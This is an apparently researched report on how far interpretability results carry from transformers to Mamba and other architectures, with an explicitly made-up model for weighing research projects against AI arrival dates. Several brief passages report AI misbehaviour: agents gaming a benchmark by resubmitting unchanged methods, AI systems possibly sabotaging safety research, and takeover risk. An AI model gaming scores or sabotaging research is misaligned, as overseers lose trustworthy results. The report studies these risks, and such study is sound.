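Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tested the two halves of ROME, causal tracing and rank-one editing, on a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. They compared it with a Pythia transformer of the same size. Their tracing started from a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", replaced Jordan with the footballer Pelé, and then restored the original activations one place at a time. They scored each place by the share of the lost probability it recovered:

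effect = (*p*_patched − *p*_corrupted) / (*p*_clean − *p*_corrupted)

For example, if the probability of "basketball" fell from 0.80 to 0.05 and restoring one activation raised it to 0.50, the effect would be 0.45/0.75, or 60%.

Across 400 facts, the pattern in Mamba resembled that in transformers. Activations at the last token of the subject mattered in the early and middle layers, and activations at the end of the prompt mattered in later layers. But in transformers, the feed-forward outputs have an effect only at the subject's last token, which is one reason people describe those layers as stores of facts. Sharma and colleagues found no component in Mamba whose effect was limited to that token. The final projection matrix in each block had a strong effect at both positions.

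Editing facts still worked in Mamba. The team tried changing each of the three large projection matrices in a Mamba block, in every layer, on 2,000 examples. All three scored high somewhere in the early to middle layers, meaning that the new fact took hold, survived rephrasing and left related facts unchanged. Some combinations of matrix and layer failed; for instance, early-layer edits to the matrix that feeds the convolution generalised poorly to rephrased questions.

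ROME's editing procedure thus carried over to Mamba better than the account of fact storage that motivated it. This is consistent with an earlier finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that, in transformers, the places causal tracing identifies are not always the best ones to edit. Attention-based methods were harder to transfer. Sharma's team had to adapt the technique of blocking attention between chosen tokens because Mamba has no attention weights to set to zero.

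### Features and circuits in both architectures

A method can work on two models that compute things quite differently, so Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the models' contents directly in *Towards Universality*. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which have the same tokenizer and training data. They then ran both models on a million tokens and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with it.

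To get baselines for the correlation, the team repeated the search between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds, and between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model.

| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Same Pythia model, different SAE seeds | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models trained from different seeds | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture did. If this holds more widely, most of the loss attributed to architecture in Premise 4 comes from retraining. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 tended to match one around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. Single neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models.

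The 0.02 may be a slight underestimate, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so twice as many features, and a larger pool tends to contain a closer match. The average also hides a difference between simple and complex features. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, but these were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, a punctuation mark or a digit. Complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. A feature for deception would presumably be complex, so researchers would be less likely to find a close match for it than for a feature that responds to commas. But complex features also matched less well between two Pythia models, so the difference is not mainly due to architecture.

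Wang and colleagues also looked for an induction circuit in Mamba. They patched one path through the network at a time and found that the state in layer 17 mattered most. In the earlier example, where "Zelda Quint" appears and "Zelda" returns later, the process would go as follows:

1. At the token just after "Quint", the convolution in layer 17 combines information about "Zelda" and "Quint".
2. The layer writes the pair into its state.
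3. When "Zelda" returns, the layer uses it to look up the pair and raises the probability of "Quint".

A transformer does the same job with two attention heads and records the pair at "Quint" itself. Mamba records it one token later, a delay Wang's team calls the off-by-one motif. They could not explain it, since nothing in the architecture appears to require it.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, had already found the same shift in a larger, 370-million-parameter Mamba model on a different task. Each prompt named three friends, repeated two of the names, and ended with "gave a necklace to". The model correctly supplied the third name about 96% of the time.

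Several kinds of ablation pointed to layer 39 of 48 as a bottleneck. Its convolution moved each name one position forward before the name entered the state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also change the model's answer at this layer by subtracting the average activation for one name and adding the average for another. The model then preferred the new name more than 95% of the time. The swap worked among the first three name positions but much less well for names that appeared a second time.

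Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also adapted two programs that search for circuits automatically, and both produced sparse circuits in Mamba. But they left most of the circuit unexplained, including what the layers before 39 do to prepare the names and how the later layers turn the result into an answer. They also found that one of the convolution's four slots was always zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code. An analyst who relied only on the published design would have missed this.

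These results suggest that knowing what induction looks like in a transformer gives a researcher a head start on Mamba. They would know which behaviour to test and what sort of stored pair to look for, but would still have to discover the convolution's role and the off-by-one shift.

### The claim that 99.98% of features align

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, September 2026) made a much stronger claim. It reported that 99.98% of the features found in Mamba-130M had a strong match in Pythia-70M. The researchers compared the middle layers of the two models over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They measured matches by Jaccard similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

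Nagaraj and colleagues counted any pair above 0.35 as aligned. They chose that threshold after seeing that the best-match scores ran from 0.234 to 0.412, and 12,285 of the 12,288 features scored above it. At a threshold of 0.5, none would have counted as aligned. If two features were each active on 1,000 tokens, even the highest score would mean that they shared only about 580. That overlap shows some similarity, but it doesn't support the description of the two models' representations as virtually identical.

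A score of 0.4 may be no higher than chance would produce. Two unrelated features, each active on a random 1% of tokens, would be expected to score about 0.005, so 0.4 between rare features would be impressive. But if one Pythia feature were active on every token, any Mamba feature active on 40% of tokens would score 0.40 against it and count as aligned, whatever either feature represented. The scores fall in a narrow range, which makes this kind of explanation worth checking.

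Nagaraj's team acknowledges that it had no baseline for chance and suggests building one from random pairs of features. That baseline would be too easy to beat, because each reported score is the best of 32,768 candidates. A fairer baseline would come from shifting one model's record by several thousand tokens, so that the two records no longer line up, and then repeating the full search for the best match.

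The dictionaries also differed in size, with 32,768 features for Pythia and 12,288 for Mamba. The larger Pythia dictionary gives each Mamba feature more chances of a good match. The study's other main observation was that one Mamba feature responded to web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in foreign words, while its Pythia counterpart responded only to line breaks after times in tables. The team hypothesizes that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine such patterns, but its smaller dictionary could also explain the difference.

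Wang and colleagues' comparison is better evidence, despite its smaller corpus, because it shows how much similarity to expect when the architecture stays the same. The 99.98% figure should count for almost nothing in an estimate of how well transformer findings transfer.

### Hybrids and diffusion language models

Hybrids are more likely than pure Mamba models to succeed today's leading transformers, since they already come closer to the frontier. But their mixture of layers creates problems that neither architecture has alone. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a model uses an induction head to continue "Zelda" with "Quint". In a transformer, they can block attention to the earlier mention and see whether the answer changes. In a hybrid, a linear-attention or Mamba layer may still carry the pair in its state. The model would then still answer "Quint", and the researcher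 might wrongly conclude that the head played no part.

They could avoid this mistake by blocking both routes. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso have already shown how to patch Mamba's recurrent state at a chosen token, which helps here. Layers that use the delta rule need a further check, because a later token with a similar key can partly erase what an earlier one stored. Methods that only read the residual stream, such as SAEs, should need less adjustment, unless the developers have changed the stream too.

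Researchers have begun to study large hybrids. The 2026 study of massive activations (a small number of activations with extremely large values) included hybrids far larger than any of the Mamba models above. But Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still list basic questions about recurrent models as open, including how the state stores information, whether it shows superposition, and how to trace causes through its updates.

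Diffusion language models could break more of the usual methods than Mamba does, even if all their layers are transformer layers. An ordinary language model writes one token at a time, so researchers can measure its behaviour by the probability of the next token. To study refusal, for example, they might compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the start of a reply to a harmful request. A diffusion model revises a whole draft over several steps, so it may settle the later words of a refusal before the first one.

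The researcher then has to choose which positions to measure and at which step. A patch at step 3 can affect later layers and also the draft that the model takes as input at step 4. An SAE might also need to work on drafts at very different stages of completion, since the activations for a nearly blank passage may look little like those for a finished one. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have started to examine attention patterns and internal representations in diffusion models but still lack a mechanistic understanding of these models.

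### How far the Mamba results reach

The experiments on Mamba and RWKV are encouraging, but they cover a small and favourable set of the possible cases. The models had between 130 million and about 7 billion parameters, and the largest was about 1/400 the size of Kimi K3. The behaviours tested were simple, such as copying a name or recalling a sport. Most comparisons used models trained on similar or identical data, and all the models learned mainly by predicting the next token.

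These conditions are good for isolating the effect of architecture, which was the purpose of the experiments. But when a new architecture replaces an old one in practice, developers would probably change the data, the training method and the size at the same time. The features that Pythia and Mamba share could come from the text they were trained on rather than from anything general about capable AI systems. A future system that learned mostly through reinforcement learning in simulated environments, for example, might not develop them.

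Mamba also has a residual stream, as transformers do, and steering, the tuned lens, the SAEs and most of the patching all read from or write to it. No experiment here tested a model without one. All the experiments also tested whether researchers could find something they already knew from transformers. A new architecture might do dangerous things in ways that have no transformer counterpart, and a study that starts from transformer features would tend to miss them. Wang and colleagues searched in both directions, but they warn that SAEs capture only some of a model's features and that the rare ones they miss may differ more between architectures.

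Premise 4 is too pessimistic if the transformer's successor is about as different from it as Mamba is. Researchers could keep most of their methods and hypotheses. They would have to redo their maps of particular models, but they would have to redo most of those for a new transformer too. The change in architecture itself would mainly make them lose the tools built for attention heads and some of the detail about where and how a mechanism works.

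However, Premise 4 matters most for long timelines, and fifteen years is long enough for a successor to emerge that resembles the transformer much less than Mamba does. The only evidence about changes that large is the historical record, in which broad ideas survived and nearly everything else needed years of new work. Premise 4 is more plausible for such changes, but the evidence is much thinner.

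### Whether the first language model is the hard part

In 2022, Paleka doubted that much of Anthropic's work besides superposition would generalise, but nobody had yet tried the other results on Mamba. The induction work has since carried over better than he expected. The attention heads did not carry over, but the algorithm did, as did several methods that he feared might fail completely. He could still be right about an architecture without a residual stream or a system that doesn't learn from text.

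The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim has a more basic reason not to worry about methods that depend on an architecture. He thinks the biggest hurdle is understanding even one AI that produces advanced language, at about the level of GPT-2 or above. Nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that speaks English, or how GPT-2 does it. He expects the second such AI to be much easier to understand than the first, just as understanding one alien mind would make it easier to understand another.

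If he is right, researchers should use whatever methods work best on the models they have, and worry about generality later. The Mamba results give his view some support, since Wang's team found Mamba's induction circuit quickly by looking for what others had spent years working out in transformers. But induction is one of the simplest things a language model does. Nobody has yet understood a whole language model of any architecture, so nobody has been able to test whether a second one is easier to understand.

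Heimersheim noted that image models seem like a considerably lower step because they are less capable. Someone who replied to him applied the same reasoning to language models. Many people want general methods because they doubt that language models will lead to AGI. If they are right, research on language models will produce an understanding of systems qualitatively weaker than the ones that matter, and the hard step will remain. The person replying accepted that some of the work would transfer, and suggested discussing how well each kind of work transfers instead of asking for generality.

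Another participant valued generality mainly as a sign of quality. On this view, different architectures that learn from the same data converge to some extent on similar algorithms, so a method that doesn't refer to attention heads is slightly more likely to have found the algorithm rather than a quirk of how transformers implement it. This is a reason to prefer general methods even if transformers last, but a weak one, because a general method can still find nothing important.

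Another argument is that people need to understand only one model at each level of capability, provided they can make a good enough case for using that one. If a company can choose between a well-understood transformer and an equally capable but opaque new design, it can deploy the transformer. Transformer-specific work would then keep its value after other developers had moved to other architectures, as long as transformers could still reach the required level of capability.

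That condition is weaker than persistence, which requires the first transformative systems to be transformers. Getting developers to make the safer choice would be difficult in practice, because a new design would usually spread by being cheaper or better. A company that kept the transformer would pay more for the same work or accept worse results. Its competitors might still switch, and their opaque models would be dangerous. The argument therefore works best where a regulator or an agreement between companies can require the model that people understand, or where the difference in cost is small.

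Current interpretability research could also help even if none of it transfers to a new architecture. One researcher who works on SAEs thinks it quite probable that a paradigm shift will come before AGI, perhaps ten years away, and still sees reasons to study today's models. Suppose researchers learned that current safety training works because current models are simple and modular inside. Finding that a later system was far more tangled would then warn them that the same training might fail. To get that warning, they would need to understand the old models well enough to recognise the difference, and have some way of looking inside the new one.

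## A worked model of research value at different arrival dates

The simple model below combines persistence and transfer with two factors the four premises leave out: how much of the research people finish in time, and how much good it can do at a given date. The model is not from a published source, and its inputs are made up. It is useful for seeing which assumptions change the choice between projects, but not for estimating what any project is worth.

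### The formula

If transformative AI arrives in *T* years, the value of a transformer-specific project is:

Value(*T*) = *L*(*T*) × *M*(*T*) × [*s*(*T*) + (1 − *s*(*T*))*t*]

Here *L* is leverage, the expected good that a unit of effort does if that date turns out to be right. *M* is the share of the research that people finish in time, *s* is persistence, the probability that the architecture persists, and *t* is transfer, the share of a finding's usefulness that remains on a different architecture. The bracket is the expected share of usefulness that findings keep, which is all of it if the architecture persists and only *t* if it changes.

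Suppose transformers have a 5% chance of being replaced each year, so that *s* = exp(−0.05*T*). Persistence is then 86% at 3 years, 61% at 10 and 37% at 20. With a transfer of 0.3, the bracketed term at 3 years is 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.90.

| Transfer | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

At a transfer of 0.3, the findings lose 38% of their value between the first date and the last. At 0.7 they lose 15%, so the date matters little even though the architecture is just as likely to change.

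The 5% rate matches the earlier estimates of persistence for broadly defined transformers at three and five years, but slightly overstates their persistence at 20 years.

### Time to finish the research

Now suppose that *M* = 1 − exp(−*T*/5), which describes research that takes five years on average. Researchers finish 45% of it within 3 years, 86% within 10 and 98% within 20. Holding leverage constant at 1, the value of transformer-specific work becomes:

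| Transfer | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

With low transfer, the work is most valuable if transformative AI arrives in a little over ten years. Until then, each extra year adds more value through finished research than it removes through lost persistence. With high transfer, the value peaks later, at about 16 years, and has barely fallen by 20. Over much of this range, architecture-specific work therefore does more good in absolute terms as the timeline lengthens, even though persistence falls throughout.

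### Comparison with architecture-general work

Suppose a general method keeps 0.8 of its value on every architecture. It doesn't reach 1 on transformers because it can't take advantage of their particular parts. If both kinds of work have the same leverage and the same lead time, *L* and *M* cancel, and the specific work is worth more as long as:

*s* > (0.8 − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

With a transfer of 0.3, persistence has to exceed 71%, which it does for about 6.7 years. That limit falls to 4.5 years with no transfer and rises to 22 years with a transfer of 0.7.

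Projects on how attention heads look up particular tokens may also miss this threshold. They depend on transformers in the strict sense, for which the earlier estimate of persistence at two to three years was only 50–75%. Unless the true figure is near the top of that range, the general method is worth more than these projects even on a very short timeline.

A funder who doesn't know the arrival date has to average over several. With weights of 40%, 40% and 20% on arrival in 3, 10 and 20 years, average persistence is 66%. At a transfer of 0.3, the specific work keeps 0.76 of its value on average, slightly less than the general method's 0.8. The specific work is the better choice only if transfer is above about 0.41.

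That average leaves out *M*, which cancels at any single date but not across several. Researchers finish more of their work if transformative AI arrives late, so the late dates, when persistence is lowest, count for more. With *M* included, the choice flips at a higher transfer, about 0.49.

A longer lead time for general work has a much larger effect. The next table compares general work that takes five years on average with general work that takes ten, with transfer set to 0.3 in both cases.

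| Type of work | Average lead time | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-specific | 5 years | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| General | 5 years | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| General | 10 years | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Against the slower general work, the specific work stays ahead for about 14 years instead of 6.7. Its average value over the three dates is 0.52, compared with 0.42 for the general work, and it would stay slightly ahead even if none of its findings transferred. Someone choosing between two projects may therefore learn more by estimating how soon each will produce usable results than by refining estimates of how much will transfer.

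### How long interpretability research takes

There is little evidence about lead times, and some of the published figures are goals. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued that people can still influence the order in which they build things. He wanted Anthropic to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027, according to *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025). That allowed roughly two years, or a little more, for a company with a large interpretability team and full access to its own models. Detecting most problems could also require much less than understanding a whole network.

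Researchers can shorten their lead times by choosing different projects. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends working directly on problems that must be solved for AGI to go well and measuring progress on proxy tasks that give empirical feedback. Such a project can produce a usable monitor long before anyone understands the whole model, while new theories of how networks compute with overlapping features may be of little use until they are nearly complete.

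The formula for *M* overstates the value of such theories because it assigns them value from the first day. Suppose a theory has two stages, each taking five years on average, and is worthless until both are done. The chance of finishing within three years is then 12%, compared with 26% for a single stage that takes ten years on average.

General work doesn't always take longer. Probing works on nearly any network, and a researcher can train a probe in an afternoon. But a funder who wants results that would still apply to a very different architecture will probably support more theory, and the longer lead time is a reasonable assumption for theory.

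### Whether automated research makes up for a short timeline

Some safety researchers argue that short timelines should lower the priority of fundamental interpretability because it would take decades to produce useful results, and advanced AI would arrive sooner.

One interpretability researcher replies that this overlooks why the timelines are short. If AI systems take over AI research, they could do decades' worth of interpretability in a few months or years. Interpretability might speed up more than other AI research, since it depends less on scarce hardware. In the model, *M* would then depend on the amount of research done before arrival instead of calendar years.

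There are good objections to treating the two as equivalent. The AI systems would get the extra research time, but the people directing them would not, and they would have to understand the results or trust the AI's advice about them. A long timeline would also include the same period of automation, after more years of human research. And AI systems might start sabotaging research at about the time they became most useful for it. A researcher who made several of these points tentatively suggested that research that fully depends on a massive speed-up should get about a third as much priority if timelines are shorter than about three years as it would if they are longer than ten. The slower general work in the table loses a similar proportion of its value, but this is a coincidence because the table's inputs are made up.

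Charbel-Raphaël, replying to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, guessed at a tenfold loss of value. The formula for *M* can't produce a drop that large between 20 years and 3, whatever the lead time, because research done at a steady rate gets at least 3/20 as far in 3 years as in 20. A tenfold loss is possible if the research has several stages and is useless until the last one.

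Automation can also lower persistence. Suppose AI triples the pace of research in the last two years of a three-year timeline. The three years then contain 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 years of research at the ordinary pace. If new architectures appear in proportion to the amount of research, persistence falls from 86% to 70%, and the bracket at a transfer of 0.3 falls from 0.90 to 0.79. The table shows how the result depends on whether interpretability research speeds up too.

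| Case | Share finished | Transformer-specific | General, same lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 45% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Only architecture research speeds up | 45% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Both speed up equally | 75% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In both cases with a speed-up, the general work is ahead by less than 1%, so the specific work loses the advantage that a short timeline would normally give it. The specific work's absolute value still rises by almost half if interpretability speeds up equally. Interpretability would need to run only 1.3 times as fast in those two years to make up for the lost persistence.

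Interpretability research may not keep pace with architecture research as AI automates both. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scored ten research areas on seven factors, such as the quality of feedback and the need for computing power, to predict where AI would first speed up progress tenfold. Higher scores mean an area is easier to automate. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21, but interpretability scored 5.53, slightly above the 5.37 for improving pre-training algorithms, the category that best fits the search for new architectures.

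That ordering depends entirely on one factor, computing power. Pre-training research scored only 2.12 on it because it needs so much computing power, while interpretability scored 7.88. Without that factor, interpretability would fall to about 4.6 and pre-training would rise to about 6.7, mainly because it is much easier to tell whether a new training method works than whether an interpretation is correct. Many recent changes to attention were also meant to improve efficiency, which the forecast scores separately, at 7.09. The scores are rough judgements from about a week's thought, so they give little reason to expect either field to speed up first.

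Safety work could also lose time while people learn to use the new systems. In a passage quoted in *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes what he considers quite an optimistic scenario. AI systems speed up research threefold for one year and tenfold for another, but safety work loses half the benefit to delays and other difficulties. He estimates that safety work would gain six additional effective years.

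Suppose those two years follow one ordinary year, and architecture research gets the full benefit of automation. Architectures would then have the equivalent of 14 ordinary years to change, and safety research would have the equivalent of nine to finish. Persistence falls to 50%, the share finished rises to 83%, and specific work is worth 0.54 while general work is worth 0.67. Automation increases the value of both, but general work gains more.

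These calculations assume that tripling research effort triples progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why it might not. A second factory can double output by making the same goods as the first, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. If tripling the effort only doubled the pace, the three years would contain five ordinary years of research. Persistence would then be 78%, and the specific work would still be worth more than general work with the same lead time.

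### What AI systems can already do

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of AI agents as interpretability researchers. Each agent had to search an SAE dictionary of 131,072 features, from a language model with 9 billion parameters, for the feature that best represented a given concept, such as Portuguese text or a company's earnings report. The agent could write test passages, see which features they activated, and revise its guesses before submitting. Tan's team then scored the chosen feature in three ways and compared it with one that experts had selected.

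| Measure | Best agent | Expert feature |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of activation relative to the other features | 75.4 | 100 |
| Separation of the concept from similar and unrelated text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Effect on the model's output when steering with the feature | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

Kimi K3 led overall, but the best agent differed from measure to measure. The first measure compares each feature with the expert's, so the expert scored 100 by definition. The difference in steering is more informative. An automated judge rated the output's relevance to the concept from 0 to 4, and the score reflects the improvement over the better of two controls. The best agent's features raised the rating by about 1.3 points, and the expert's raised it by 2.3.

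Agents were therefore good at finding features that correlate with a concept but much worse at finding ones that control the model's behaviour. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements. Anyone using agents to find a deception feature would have to check its causal effect especially carefully.

Agents do better when they can keep testing their explanations. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent propose competing explanations of a feature and test them on targeted prompts. The results were better than labels a model produced in one attempt. Agents can also use mechanistic tools such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools have not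 clearly helped interpretability agents, which can also work from behaviour alone. If that doesn't change, agents may make little use of the interpretability tools people are building for them.

Agents have had more success in alignment research that has a clear score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) covered a wider range of problems, giving teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw its score and tried again.

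The best methods also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers.

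This comparison favours the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, which is why Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The comparison is still good evidence that agents can supply many promising methods cheaply. Running the model cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers were paid.

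It is weaker evidence about interpretability, where there is seldom a reliable score to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to supervise. Automated research could therefore contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Chen's monitor caught cheating in only 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, and most of it was agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. But rules and benchmarks defined what counted as cheating in that study, and an agent that mislabels a feature in good faith doesn't break any rule.

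### Handing over unfinished research

Unfinished research can still be useful if an AI takes it over, as Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. People can use a partly developed agenda to direct the AI to a problem they consider important, instead of relying on its judgement about what to study.

The model can include this by replacing *M* with *M* + (1 − *M*)*h*, where *h* is the share of its value that unfinished research keeps. With a three-year timeline, a transfer of 0.3 and no handover (*h* = 0), specific work with a five-year lead time is worth twice as much as general work with a ten-year lead time. If *h* is 0.3 for both, the specific work is worth only 1.4 times as much. Handover helps general work more because more of it is unfinished when transformative AI arrives.

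The experiment by Chen and colleagues offers some evidence about *h*. They compared 30 runs in which agents began with a researcher's idea with 30 in which agents chose their own, and the two groups performed similarly. This suggests that a human's choice of direction adds little when there is a clear score to improve. The experiment didn't test whether earlier human research is useful, because agents in both groups read the same literature survey. Removing the survey from a run on sycophancy reduced the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible gain, but with only one run per condition, the difference could be chance.

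The agents also used a specific interpretability finding. To defend against jailbreaks, they combined safety training with edits to the refusal direction, which Andy Arditi and colleagues had described two years earlier. That work was already published, so this is stronger evidence that existing findings are useful to AI researchers than that half-finished agendas are.

One commenter on Nesov's post argued that AI companies' leaders would decide what their AI researchers worked on, so a research agenda they didn't respect would probably go nowhere. Another replied that people outside the companies could pursue it themselves, as they do today, because at least one company would keep selling access to a nearly leading model. Others doubted this, arguing that companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research or restrict access to their best models, and that a three-month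 lead could become a very large gap in ability once progress accelerated. The value of *h* may therefore be lower for independent researchers than for people inside a leading company.

Charbel-Raphaël raised the possibility that *h* is negative, because unfinished work that is mistaken could lead AI researchers to entrench a bad idea. He suggested that it might be better to give them less guidance, but of higher quality.

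### Postponing engineering-heavy work

If AI systems will soon do some research cheaply, people can sometimes gain by waiting. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* gives a condition for when waiting loses nothing. Suppose a new research tool will arrive in *a* years and a project will then take *d* years. If nobody will use the results for at least *a* + *d* years, starting now gains nothing. The essay's example is a study of how to exploit the natural resources of Uranus. Nobody can use the results until people can get there.

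One alignment researcher applies similar reasoning to programming-heavy projects. They suggest assuming that coding time halves every year, then asking why a project has to happen now instead of in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering. They judged that half of their own 2024 papers were mistimed, including one that studied attacks on models that were soon outdated. They make exceptions for work that is urgent for security, removes an obstacle for other researchers or builds lasting skills.

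Waiting also helps with architecture-specific tools, because developers may reveal more about the architecture in the meantime. At the model's 5% yearly risk of an architecture change, a tool built three years before transformative AI has a 14% chance of being designed for the wrong architecture, compared with 5% for a tool built one year before. Researchers could write a detailed plan for a circuit-tracing program now and have agents build it later for whichever architecture is in use.

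Postponing a project can save work, but the result may come too late. Suppose a project takes a year if it starts now, or three months if it starts in two years. If transformative AI arrives in three years, postponing the project saves nine months of work and still leaves nine months to use the result. If it arrives in two years, the project won't have started. Postponement therefore makes most sense for engineering that agents will be able to do long before anyone needs it, and less sense for work whose results would help people supervise those agents.

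### What the model leaves out

The model uses the same transfer value for every successor, but a long timeline could produce an architecture that resembles the transformer much less than Mamba does. If transfer fell from 0.7 at 3 years to 0.3 at 20, the bracket would fall from 0.96 to 0.56, a steeper drop than if transfer stayed at either value.

It also assumes that findings keep their full value whenever transformers persist, which is more realistic for tools than for results about one model. Correcting this would require a separate probability for each kind of output.

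The risk of replacement is constant in the model and depends only on time or research effort. If an unforeseen breakthrough brought transformative AI in three years, the chance that the architecture would still be in use could be far below 86%.

None of the terms in the basic formula can be negative, so it leaves out the possibility that research does harm. For example, a faulty deception detector could persuade a company to deploy a dangerous system. This risk may be greatest on a short timeline, when people have the least time to check results and the most reason to rely on automated research.

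The model also treats a project in isolation. It doesn't subtract the value of work that others would have done anyway, or add the value of skills that researchers take to their next project. And it holds leverage constant, although finished research might do much more good at one date than at another.

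## How funders and researchers should weight timelines when choosing projects

The worked model held leverage constant, but a funder has to estimate it. How much an arrival date should count in a decision depends both on how likely it is and on how much good a unit of work could do if it turned out to be right:

expected value = Σ P(*T*) × *L*(*T*) × *U*(*T*)

Here *P* is the probability of arrival in *T* years and *L* is leverage. *U* is how useful the project's results would be on that date, allowing for unfinished research and changes in architecture. Suppose transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late, and work does three times as much good if it arrives early. The weights, *P* × *L*, are 0.9 and 0.7, so the early date should count for more even though it is less than half as likely.

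Leverage cancels out on any single date, but across several it favours the projects that do best on the dates with the most weight.

### Forethought's estimates

In January 2026, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill of Forethought compared three scenarios, in which AI research and development becomes fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI in a world much like today's. By 2035, other companies or a government project may have taken the lead, perhaps after a slump when developers reached the limits of the current paradigm. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

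Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways safety work can do good. If it lowers the risk of an AI takeover, its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. If it improves such a future, for example by preventing a coup, its value is the improvement multiplied by the probability of avoiding a takeover. Most interpretability research mainly addresses takeover risk, but a method for finding loyalties that a company's leaders had secretly trained into a model would also help prevent coups.

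They then estimated how good a future without a takeover would be on each date. They assumed that almost all the value lies in a near-best future, which has to meet four conditions. Each probability in the table applies only if the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
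| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and can trade with those who disagree | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Product, as published | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

If automation comes in 2035 instead of 2027, the future is 29% more valuable by Taylor's figures and 54% more valuable by MacAskill's. They summarise this as a 30–50% increase.

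The calculation has a small error. Taylor's four entries for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which makes 2035 about 75% better than 2045, not the published 93%. A more important weakness is that the 30–50% depends heavily on guesses. Taylor and MacAskill name extreme concentration of power as the main reason short timelines lower the value of the future, but that row alone makes 2035 only 5–8% better than 2027. The rows on values and reflection each contribute 10–22%, and Taylor calls her numbers in both illegible guesses. MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection.

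Both authors say they began by expecting long timelines to have the best futures. They now think a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked short timelines first. They consider the structure of the calculation more important than its results.

Taylor and MacAskill's practical advice depends on how much a particular person could reduce takeover risk, which they did not estimate. Someone who could lower the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now meet this condition. They are less convinced that funders do, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively without time to train people and start organisations. They suggest that funders focus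 on scenarios closer to 2035, when money may also buy research labour from AI systems that people can control. For work on improving a future without a takeover, they tentatively recommend focusing on longer timelines, such as 2045.

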